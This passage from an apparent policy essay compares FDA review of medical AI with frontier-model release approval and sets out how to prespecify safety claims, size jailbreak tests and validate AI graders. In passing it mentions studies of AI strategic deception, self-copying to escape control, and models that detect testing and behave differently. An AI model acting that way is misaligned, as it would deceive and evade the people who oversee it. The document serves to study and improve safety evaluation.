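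The raw difference in recall rates is threefold, but makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, against 2.1% of standalone programs, so the type of device may explain part of the gap. After adjusting for this and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with a clinical study had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year, compared with 4.9% for one without. The ranges around these estimates, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, overlap almost completely. The two studies also cover many of the same devices, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Missing evidence is a plausible warning sign, but neither study shows that a trial would have prevented the recalls.

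### Chains of equivalence

A device that the FDA clears through 510(k) can become the predicate, or basis for comparison, for a later device. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced these chains of predicates for 98 programs that analyse medical images. For the 73 that only prioritise urgent scans or mark suspicious spots, they found no mismatch in function with the earlier devices in their chains. The other 25 help with diagnosis, and their chains all lead back to two devices.

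One of the two is OsteoDetect, which finds bone fractures. The maker of Transpara, a program that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, named OsteoDetect as its predicate, the earlier device to which it claimed equivalence. Makers of eight more breast-imaging programs then named Transpara as theirs. In the other family, the maker of a program that detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound claimed equivalence to one that examines breast lesions.

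To clear a new device by comparison with one already on the market (the predicate), the FDA must decide whether the two have the same intended use and whether any new technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA did not judge mammography software by how well it detected fractures, because it can define a use broadly enough to cover both fractures and tumours and still ask for tests on mammograms.

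A chain can also cause harm less obviously, through small losses that add up. Suppose a regulator accepts any device whose sensitivity is within two percentage points of its predicate's. If the first device catches 90% of cases and each successor is two points worse than the one before, the fifth successor catches 80%, even though every device met the rule. An AI developer that releases each model because it is about as safe as the last one runs the same risk.

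### Rigour and transparency

Diab and Lotter (2025) distinguish the rigour of the evidence for a device (how good it is) from its transparency (how much of it is public). Researchers who work from the FDA's public summaries can observe transparency but can only infer rigour.

Youssef and colleagues found that none of the 98 summaries included the instructions for labelling training images, and that 56 did not explain how the maker established the right answers. FDA reviewers may still have seen this information. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a submission can contain clinical and nonclinical studies, software tests and cybersecurity tests. Similarly, the 43% of devices "without clinical validation" are those for which researchers found no published validation. Lee and colleagues linked recalls to missing reports of validation,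 but the validation itself may have been done.

For 218 devices, the documents state that there was no clinical study, so the gap is in the evidence itself, although bench tests may have been enough for some of them. For another 180, the documents give no information, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was a study. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that missing publications do not prove poor oversight, but point out that doctors and patients still cannot judge the device for themselves.

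Readers have less reason to excuse missing tests in a frontier model's system card than in an FDA summary. A reviewer with the power to refuse the device may have seen a test that the FDA summary omits, but perhaps nobody outside the company has seen one that a system card omits. A long and very transparent system card can also describe weak tests.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not cleared it. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) describes a different product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, as the first AI sepsis software that the agency authorised. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite Epic's model in their criticism of FDA clearance,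 but it is an example of what can happen without any review.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

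Much of the difference came from the reference standard. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by recognising patients whom doctors were already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and ignored any alert that came after a clinician had acted. Epic's figure may have been correct under its own definition, but hospitals needed to know whether the model would warn them about patients they had missed.

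Testing at one outside hospital would not have been enough either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external tests. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. A model can predict poorly and still have this effect, since even an inaccurate alarm may make staff look at a patient sooner.

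Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system tunes on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

| Version | Tested by | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Michigan researchers, 2021 | 0.63 |
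| First | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time Epic's figures held up, but most alerts are still wrong. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

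FDA clearance does not necessarily mean that a device met its performance target. In April 2026 the agency cleared a rival sepsis program from Bayesian Health after a study at four hospitals. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) lists a requirement that the lower end of the confidence interval exceed 80%, both for the share of sepsis cases flagged and for the share of other patients correctly left unflagged. The program flagged 79.4% of the sepsis cases, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%, so if the listing is accurate, the FDA cleared the device even though it missed the target for sepsis cases.

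### Kim's case against treating AI as a device

Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the FDA should never have put machine-learned models in the same category as catheters and leg braces. Congress wrote the device law in 1976 for physical objects. An engineer can learn a lot about a catheter's safety from its width and material, but very little about how a neural network will behave from its design. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained a language model, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Two AI devices with "the same technological characteristics" may therefore perform quite differently.

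Kim also objects to the risk classes. Because the class depends on intended use, software that analyses snoring and software that assesses strokes are both in Class II. Of the 1,247 AI devices he counted, only 16 were in Class III, and 96% came through 510(k). Users may also go beyond a device's intended use. If a program that only moves urgent scans up the queue is usually right, doctors may start to treat its flag as a diagnosis, a use nobody has tested.

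Kim proposes a modest reform that would require an AI device to match its predicate's performance on recent data from outside its training set. More radical options are to create a new FDA centre for medical AI or to regulate it like drugs, which companies have to test on people and which also work in ways nobody fully understands.

Kim overstates how little the current system demands. He writes that 510(k) has no testing requirements, but the special controls for retinal software require clinical performance data. His evidence for lax review includes a count of how many makers disclosed a trial, which measures transparency. His point about equivalence is stronger, since a similar design is poor evidence of similar performance. His argument also gives little support to opponents of approval for AI, because he wants regulators to demand more evidence before release. The IDx-DR trial is close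 to what he has in mind.

Frontier models differ from diagnostic devices in four ways that weaken the comparison. People use them for almost anything. Their worst harms may be extremely severe but so rare that a study the size of IDx-DR's would probably never observe one. A frontier model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which IDx-DR could not do. Finally, developers frequently update their models and safeguards, but a trial result applies only to one locked version.

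### Should frontier models need approval?

Under an FDA-style system, a developer could not release a frontier model until a public body had reviewed the evidence and approved the release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees this as the last of four steps in regulation, after rules on risk assessment, security and data-centre monitoring. Regulators would base their decision on independent tests. If the results were not good enough, they could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield argues that the burden would be bearable because only a few very rich companies train such models, and compliance would cost little compared with training.

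The history of medical approval gives some support for requiring evidence before release. IDx had to satisfy the FDA before it could sell its product, so it paid for a trial it could have failed. Epic faced no such requirement, and hospitals had used its model for about three years before the Michigan results appeared. But the 510(k) record shows that requiring approval before sale does not produce good evidence unless the regulator asks for it.

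Opponents worry about delay, because a model awaiting approval cannot help anyone find software flaws or do research. The FDA itself now treats a patient's lack of access to a potentially life-saving treatment as a safety concern. Supporters can reply that review need not take years. The FDA decided on IDx-DR in three months, and SecureBio tested OpenAI's updated GPT-6.2 Astra in a week. A law could also set a deadline and exempt less capable models. But even three months per release would be a serious obstacle. Belfield assumed that each company would train a frontier model only once or twice a year, but OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026 alone.

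Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture. AI developers have most of the expertise, and large ones can afford paperwork that small competitors cannot. The FDA once ran a pilot scheme that gave nine companies a faster route to approval for their software, based partly on their culture. Some senators objected that the scheme exceeded the agency's powers, and the FDA eventually agreed. The best reply to the concern about capture is that developers now approve their own models, so even a weak regulator would add a check. That holds only if the public does not mistake approval for proof of safety. It would help if regulators published the reasons for their decisions and used reviewers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays.

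Measurement is a harder problem. Even for sepsis, where researchers have the patients' records, the number of cases and a model's measured performance depend on the definition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC of the second version of Epic's prediction model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of "meaningful help" with a biological weapon. Outside certification of medical AI also requires a great deal of varied data and experts to label it, according to Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

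Supporters can answer that developers already rely on these same tests when they release models, so tests too poor for a regulator are too poor for developers as well. A regulator could also begin with requirements that do not depend on settled science, such as a fixed version of the model, limits set in advance, complete results and an independent rerun. This is a good reason to regulate the testing process now, but until somebody can justify a pass mark, approval would depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement.

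Finally, a frontier model has no single intended use for a regulator to approve. The regulator could instead approve a release against a list of specific dangers. The developer would have to show, for example, that the model with its safeguards gives novices little help in making a known biological weapon, but not that the model is good at everything people might ask of it. Most developers' safety frameworks already work this way. But approval would cover only the dangers on the list. Drug regulators have a similar problem when doctors prescribe a medicine for an untested purpose, though trials have at least established a safe dose. As Kim points out, AI has no equivalent of a dose limit, so a regulator would also need to monitor how people use the model after its release and have the power to restrict it.

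## Fix the claim, the limit and the number of tests in advance

Under an approval system, a developer might claim that its model gives novices "little help" with a weapon. No test result clearly contradicts that claim, because nobody has defined "little". "Safe to release" is even harder to contradict. Before testing starts, the developer needs to turn such phrases into claims that a test could refute, set a limit for each, and work out how many attempts the test must include.

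### A claim that could fail

Suppose a developer is about to release a chat model to the public and worries that it might help people make biological weapons. The developer writes down this release claim: when people without specialist training ask the public app for help with a biological weapon, and every safeguard is on, the model gives usable dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

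The claim applies only to one group of users, one purpose and one set of safeguards, so it doesn't cover trained virologists, or businesses that reach the model through their own software, where different filters may operate.

The terms "attempt" and "usable dangerous help" still need definitions. An attempt might be one conversation of up to 20 messages, since a user whose request is refused will usually rephrase it. Usable dangerous help might be an answer containing at least one correct step that a novice could follow but would not find in an hour of web searching. Specialists could apply that definition but would sometimes disagree, so the developer should decide beforehand whose view prevails.

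The developer must also decide what counts as failing the test. It should reject the claim unless the test shows a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it instead accepted the claim unless the test showed a rate above 1 in 1,000, ten attempts without a failure would be enough to pass. The stricter rule gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly, because an inconclusive result is a fail. It also prevents the developer from deciding, after seeing the score, that the test was too weak to count. The IDx-DR trial used this kind of rule, and its data had to show that sensitivity and specificity were above set limits.

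Other dangers need their own claims. One might be that novices with the model complete at most five percentage points more of a mock weapons project than novices with only a search engine. Another might be that the model exceeds its user's permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 unsupervised coding tasks. All these numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to defend its limits by estimating how many people will try and how much harm a success could do.

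### Whether the test supports the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, for a way to compare a claim with its evidence. The reader identifies what the developer claims, what it tested, and what links the two. The claim may be about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, or a construct, an abstraction such as reasoning or trustworthiness, which they can't.

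Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The same score is weaker evidence of ability in specialised science in general, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. They find that it gives very little support to the claim that a model has general reasoning ability.

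They describe five types of validity, and a test of the biological weapons claim could fall short on any of them.

| Type | Question | Possible weakness in the weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Every prompt is in English |
| Criterion | Do its results agree with an established measure, or predict a real outcome? | Nobody has compared the results with what novices achieve in a mock project |
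| Construct | Does it measure the intended concept and nothing else? | The model passes because the prompts confuse it, although its safeguards are weak |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Staff wrote the prompts, and real users write differently |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the results? | The developer trains the model to pass, and it starts refusing biology students |

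Testers always have to check content and external validity. Criterion validity matters most when they use one measurement to support a claim about something else measurable, such as using exam scores to predict performance in a laboratory. Construct validity is essential when the claim is about an abstraction.

The hypothetical developer replaced dangerousness with a narrower criterion, usable dangerous help, whose instances specialists can count. This makes the claim testable but may leave out some of the danger. For example, a user might collect twenty harmless-looking answers in separate conversations and combine them into a method for causing harm. Developers can make almost any claim easier to prove by narrowing it, so a reviewer should ask whether a narrow claim still covers the harm that people fear.

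For some dangers, a test with strong external validity may not exist. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could let an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and copying itself to other computers. Three raters judged each study's construct, content and external validity, with the majority deciding. No study achieved high external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment could achieve it for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous.

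The ratings also depended on how strict the raters were. Under conservative scoring, the evidence made it "highly implausible" that models had situational awareness (knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances), but generous scoring could change the verdict to "weakly plausible". A developer that judges the validity of its own test after seeing the result can also choose how strict to be, so it should write down that judgement, with reasons, before the test.

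A claim that a new model is safer than the last one needs as much care. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on tests that count successful attacks, argues that using the same procedure twice is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Suppose a developer trains a new model to resist 500 jailbreaks, then tries those same jailbreaks on the old and new models. The success rate will be lower for the new model even if it is just as vulnerable to jailbreaks invented later.

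### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic made the precise-sounding claim that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The comparison was with the speed of the work without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*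 (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a safety threshold is useful only if the developer has to show that it is still below the threshold, and Anthropic could not rule out a factor of two or more based on its private estimate. METR had been harsher about the previous edition, from February 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the edition did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

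Anthropic had also revised the threshold twice that year. The factor of two comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The February version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to the policy's version history, readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic settled on the rate of progress, which is harder to double because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

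The second revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. Under the new wording, progress must be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

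The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose capabilities rose by at most 10 points a year before AI helped with the research. New ideas have since become harder to find, so progress would now be 6 points a year without AI, but it is 12 with AI. AI has doubled the rate, but progress is only 20% faster than the old record, so Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold. According to Benzinga's summary, the public statement in August used only the first baseline.

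"Double" needs a definition too. Anthropic uses it to mean two years' growth in one. If the effective computing power behind the models normally grows ninefold in a year, double the rate is therefore 81-fold growth, not eighteenfold.

Both revisions ruled out readings under which the company would have crossed the threshold sooner. Anthropic published the changes with its reasons, and nothing in its changelog suggests that it was trying to avoid crossing. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But when a company redefines a limit a week before the date on which it measures itself, outsiders have to trust its motives. The definition also has practical consequences, because once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, its policy requires an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report it publishes on that model.

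People still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. She bases her argument on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

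Anthropic could have named one capability index, one baseline period and one method of calculation in advance. It could then have claimed, with 95% confidence, that the index was rising at less than twice the baseline rate. METR could have checked that claim with a single calculation. Deciding whether AI caused the acceleration would still have required judgement.

### How many attempts a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires

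The hypothetical developer has a limit of 1 in 1,000 and must decide how many attempts to run. If the true rate of dangerous help is p, one attempt is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the highest rate that would still produce n harmless attempts at least 5% of the time, so it is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, it is close to 2.996/n.

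By the rule of three in statistics, the upper bound on the failure rate after n independent attempts with no failures is about 3/n. A hundred attempts without a failure can therefore rule out only rates above 3%, and the developer needs about 3,000 to support its claim. Even then, a model with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass one such test in twenty.

A good model can also fail the test. Suppose its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit. The chance of 3,000 attempts without a failure is about 74%, so the model would fail the test about a quarter of the time. The developer can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures and running more attempts, as long as it chooses both numbers beforehand.

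| Failures allowed | Attempts | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,800 | 92% | 31% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 99% | 45% |
| 10 | 17,000 | over 99% | 76% |

Each row gives roughly the same protection against a model at the limit, so a regulator could accept any of them. A developer that expects its model to be only slightly better than the limit should plan for a large test. All the figures assume that the grader catches every failure, which is rarely true.

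### Repeated prompts count for less

If the model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse the same request again, so the second refusal adds little information. Because writing 3,000 good prompts is expensive, the developer might write 100 and run each of them 30 times, but those 3,000 attempts would provide less evidence than running 3,000 different prompts once each.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how alike the repeats of a prompt are. It is 0 if two attempts at the same prompt are no more alike than attempts at different prompts, and 1 if every repeat gives the same result. With m repeats of each prompt, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and dividing the number of attempts by it gives the equivalent number of independent attempts. If m is 30 and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2, or 6.8. The 3,000 attempts then count as about 441 independent ones, and the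 upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.68%, nearly seven times the limit.

Further repeats would barely help. As m grows, the equivalent number of attempts approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ, which here is 100/0.2, or 500, so the bound cannot fall below 0.6%. The developer needs more than 600 different prompts to support the claim at this correlation, however often it repeats them. It could run 680 prompts 30 times each (20,400 attempts), 1,080 prompts five times each (5,400), or 3,000 prompts once each.

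The developer cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. They could estimate it on a version of the model with weaker safeguards, or assume a pessimistic value. The formula is only an approximation when failures are this rare. Different prompts can also be related. If an AI model produces 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, they may behave much like 100 prompts repeated 30 times each. The problem is less severe when one person writes all the prompts or most of them use the same jailbreak.

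### What a persistent user can do

A rate of 1 in 1,000 is less reassuring when a user can try repeatedly, and software can make 1,000 attempts in an afternoon. By the pass@k formula, the user's chance of at least one success is about 1% after 10 independent attempts, 10% after 100, and 63% after 1,000.

A user who repeats a single prompt will usually do worse than the formula's estimate, because the results are correlated. Varying the wording will bring the user closer to the estimate, and a skilled user who learns from each refusal could exceed it. The developer can limit the number of attempts by blocking an account after ten suspicious requests, although a determined user will open another.

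The release claim should therefore specify how many attempts it assumes. To claim that a user who makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of success, the developer would need a success rate of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 independent attempts with no successes. Few developers could find that many different realistic prompts, so they might do better to improve account blocking and test it separately.

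A success rate on a fixed set of prompts is the wrong measure for skilled attackers, because they look for one method that works and reuse it. A better claim might be that ten experienced testers, each with 40 hours, find no method that works on most forbidden requests. Such a test is much smaller and doesn't give a rate, but it is closer to what an attacker would do.

The total number of attempts matters too. If the public makes 50,000 attempts in a year, a model exactly at the limit will give dangerous help about 50 times. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much one answer helps, so the definition of usable help needs as much thought as the numerical limit.

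### Reused tests and selected results

The rule of three assumes that the developer runs the test once and reports whatever happens. Suppose the first run produces two failures. The engineers train the model to refuse those two prompts, then run the same 3,000 prompts again without a failure. This shows that they fixed the model's responses to two prompts, but the model may still give dangerous help just as often on prompts outside the set, so the 0.1% bound no longer holds. Developers can use one set of prompts to find and repair weaknesses, but they need a fresh set for the final test.

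Choosing which run to report makes a lucky pass more likely, even if every run uses fresh prompts. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten such versions on new prompts and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With twenty versions it is 64%. A developer that plans for ten tests can compensate by cutting the allowed chance of a lucky pass from 5% to 0.5% per test, which increases the number of clean attempts each test requires from about 3,000 to about 5,300.

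Selection can also happen within a single run, without any dishonesty. A team might find two failures in 3,000 attempts, reread both answers and decide that neither was usable. The reported upper bound on the failure rate would then fall from 0.21% to 0.1%. Each decision may be defensible, but nobody has reread the other 2,998 answers for missed failures. Dropping ambiguous prompts or changing the model's settings after seeing the results causes the same kind of bias.

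### The written protocol

A protocol prevents this by recording the decisions before anyone knows which of them will help. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies on AI evaluation practice, groups their recommendations into five stages, two of which, design and "before execution", come before anybody runs a test. For the weapons claim, the developer might write:

| Decision | Entry in the protocol |
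|---|---|
| Claim | Usable dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts by untrained users of the public app |
| System | The exact model version, safeguards and settings that the public will get |
| Prompts | 3,000 different requests by specialist writers, each run once, none used before |
| Scoring | The definition of usable help, the grader's instructions, and who settles disputes |
| Pass rule | No failures, so that the 95% upper bound is below 0.1% |
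| Incomplete attempts | Rerun once after a crash, then count as a failure |
| Validity | Why the prompts resemble real requests, and which users and languages they leave out |
| After a failure | No release until the developer has changed the safeguards and passed a test on new prompts |

The developer should give a dated copy of the claim, the limit and the number of tests to someone outside the team that trained the model, who can later compare it with the results. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, proposes making part of this compulsory. Before deploying AI in a critical field such as health care, a company would have to state which capability claims its evaluations support and why those evaluations are valid evidence.

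Anthropic, by contrast, stopped using prespecified evaluations in October 2024 and instead required its staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. The drawback of this flexibility is that it leaves more to judgment, and in February 2026 the company acknowledged that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

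A developer can write a new protocol for each release, using its latest tests, a week before the final run. This avoids the problem Anthropic rightly points out, that a test written two years ahead would probably be obsolete. The developer can also explore the model in any other way, but it may use the extra results only to stop a release, not to support a claim that failed. If the team finds a fault in the protocol before seeing any results, it can correct the fault and log the date and reason. If it finds the fault after seeing results, it needs new prompts.

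For some dangers, including the acceleration of AI research, nobody may be able to write a numerical pass rule that deserves much confidence. The developer can still state in advance who will judge, what evidence they will consider and which findings would lead them to reject the release.

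## Check the automated tests and their graders

The hypothetical developer runs its 3,000 prompts, and an AI grader flags 90 of the answers as usable dangerous help. The protocol allows no failures, but the developer cannot interpret the 90 flags until it knows how often the grader raises false alarms and how often it misses harmful answers.

### Compare the grader with experts

To validate the grader, the developer has specialists label a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts or knowing which version of the model wrote each answer. A random sample measures specificity well but sensitivity poorly, because if 1% of answers are harmful, 500 random answers will contain only about five harmful ones. The developer can add harmful answers from a version of the model with weaker safeguards, provided they resemble what the final model would write. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*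 (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) notes that expert labels are too slow and expensive for continuous testing, so evaluators mainly use them to calibrate cheaper methods.

Simple agreement with the experts can be misleading. In the earlier table of 1,000 answers, the grader and the experts agreed on 971, or 97.1%, but a grader that cleared every answer would have agreed on 950. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The grader flagged 5.9% of answers and the experts flagged 5%. If both had flagged answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 89.7% of them. Kappa is therefore 0.72 for the grader in the table, compared with 0 for a grader that clears every answer.

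The experts make mistakes too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams run by AI, cites a study in which 28 people graded programming work using the same marking instructions and almost never agreed consistently. In a British medical exam, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. At least two specialists should therefore label each answer separately, with a third to settle disagreements, much as three readers graded the photographs in the IDx-DR trial. The developer should report how well the specialists agreed with one another and with the grader.

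Some published checks of AI graders rely on other AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers that Gemini had marked wrong and judged that about 3% of them, or roughly 170, might be right. Nobody reported a similar audit of the 52,929 answers that Gemini had marked right. If 1% of those were wrong, Gemini made about 530 errors that the audit could not have found.

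Kelly and colleagues also had two AI models classify the causes of the failures. The models' labels matched in 84% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81. That is good agreement, but two AI models can make the same mistake, and the researchers only spot-checked the labels.

### Correct the score for the grader's errors

Suppose that validation puts the grader's sensitivity at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.98. The share of answers it flags has two parts: 90% of the harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the observed rate is 0.90p + 0.02(1 − p). Solving for p gives a general formula:

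true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for AI graders and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists use the formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The 90 flags are 3% of 3,000 answers. The estimated true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.01/0.88, or 1.14%. That is about 34 harmful answers.

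| Answers flagged | Observed rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | Below zero, so report as zero |
| 60 | 2% | 0% |
| 90 | 3% | 1.14% |
| 150 | 5% | 3.41% |

With a specificity of 0.98, the grader would raise about 60 flags on a perfectly safe model, and chance could push that count as high as about 72. The developer therefore cannot distinguish an observed rate below 2% from zero. The release claim concerns a rate of 0.1%, which this grader alone could not support however many prompts the developer ran.

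The accuracy of the correction also depends on how well the grader was validated. If the specificity of 98% came from 490 correct verdicts on 500 harmless answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from 96.4% to 98.9%. At the lower end, the 90 flags are consistent with no harmful answers, while at the upper end, the estimated true rate of harmful answers is 2.1%.

Graders may also favour models from their own family, which share their style and blind spots. Suppose two models each give dangerous help in 2% of answers, and a grader catches 90% of the harmful answers from a competitor's model but only 60% of those from a model in its own family. If the developer validates the grader on the competitor's answers and applies the same correction to both models, it will report 2.0% for the competitor's model and 1.3% for the one in the grader's family. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*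 (2026) identifies this kind of difference between models as the key risk of sharing one calibration. Kelly and colleagues used a Gemini grader to mark Gemini models along with their competitors, and an audit confined to answers marked wrong would not reveal leniency towards the Gemini models. A developer that grades its own model with a closely related one should measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model it compares. It can also add a grader from another company and send disagreements to the experts.

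### Read the flagged answers and some of the others

Specialists can easily read 90 answers. At these error rates, they should expect about 59 to be false alarms and 31 to be harmful, in which case the model has failed its test.

Suppose the next version draws 60 flags on 3,000 new prompts, and the specialists judge all 60 answers harmless. This is weaker evidence than 3,000 answers known to be harmless, because the grader misses a tenth of harmful answers. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(3,000 × 0.90), or 0.11%, just over the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have needed about 3,330 prompts, or 6,000 with a grader that caught only half of the harmful answers. It should therefore validate the grader before deciding how many prompts to use.

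When people check every flag, a false alarm only adds reading time, so the developer can set the grader to flag anything doubtful, accepting lower specificity for higher sensitivity.

Specialists should also read a random sample of the cleared answers, in case the grader does worse on this model than it did in validation. A modest sample can reveal only large problems. If specialists read 300 of the 2,940 cleared answers and find them all harmless, about 28 of the rest could still be harmful.

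The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search for misuse that Anthropic apparently did not test for missed cases. Anthropic had discovered that, for eleven months, its bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' conversations with its models. It searched every message the contractors had sent using Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The article doesn't mention anyone checking a sample of unflagged transcripts. Without that check, or a trial of the search on planted examples, nobody can estimate how much misuse it missed.

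### One success and consistent success

A perfect grader can still produce a misleading score if the test measures the wrong thing. Standard benchmarks often report how many questions a model answers correctly on one try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how consistently a model gets the same kind of question right. They grouped their 544 questions into 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, and ran every question six times. They then estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

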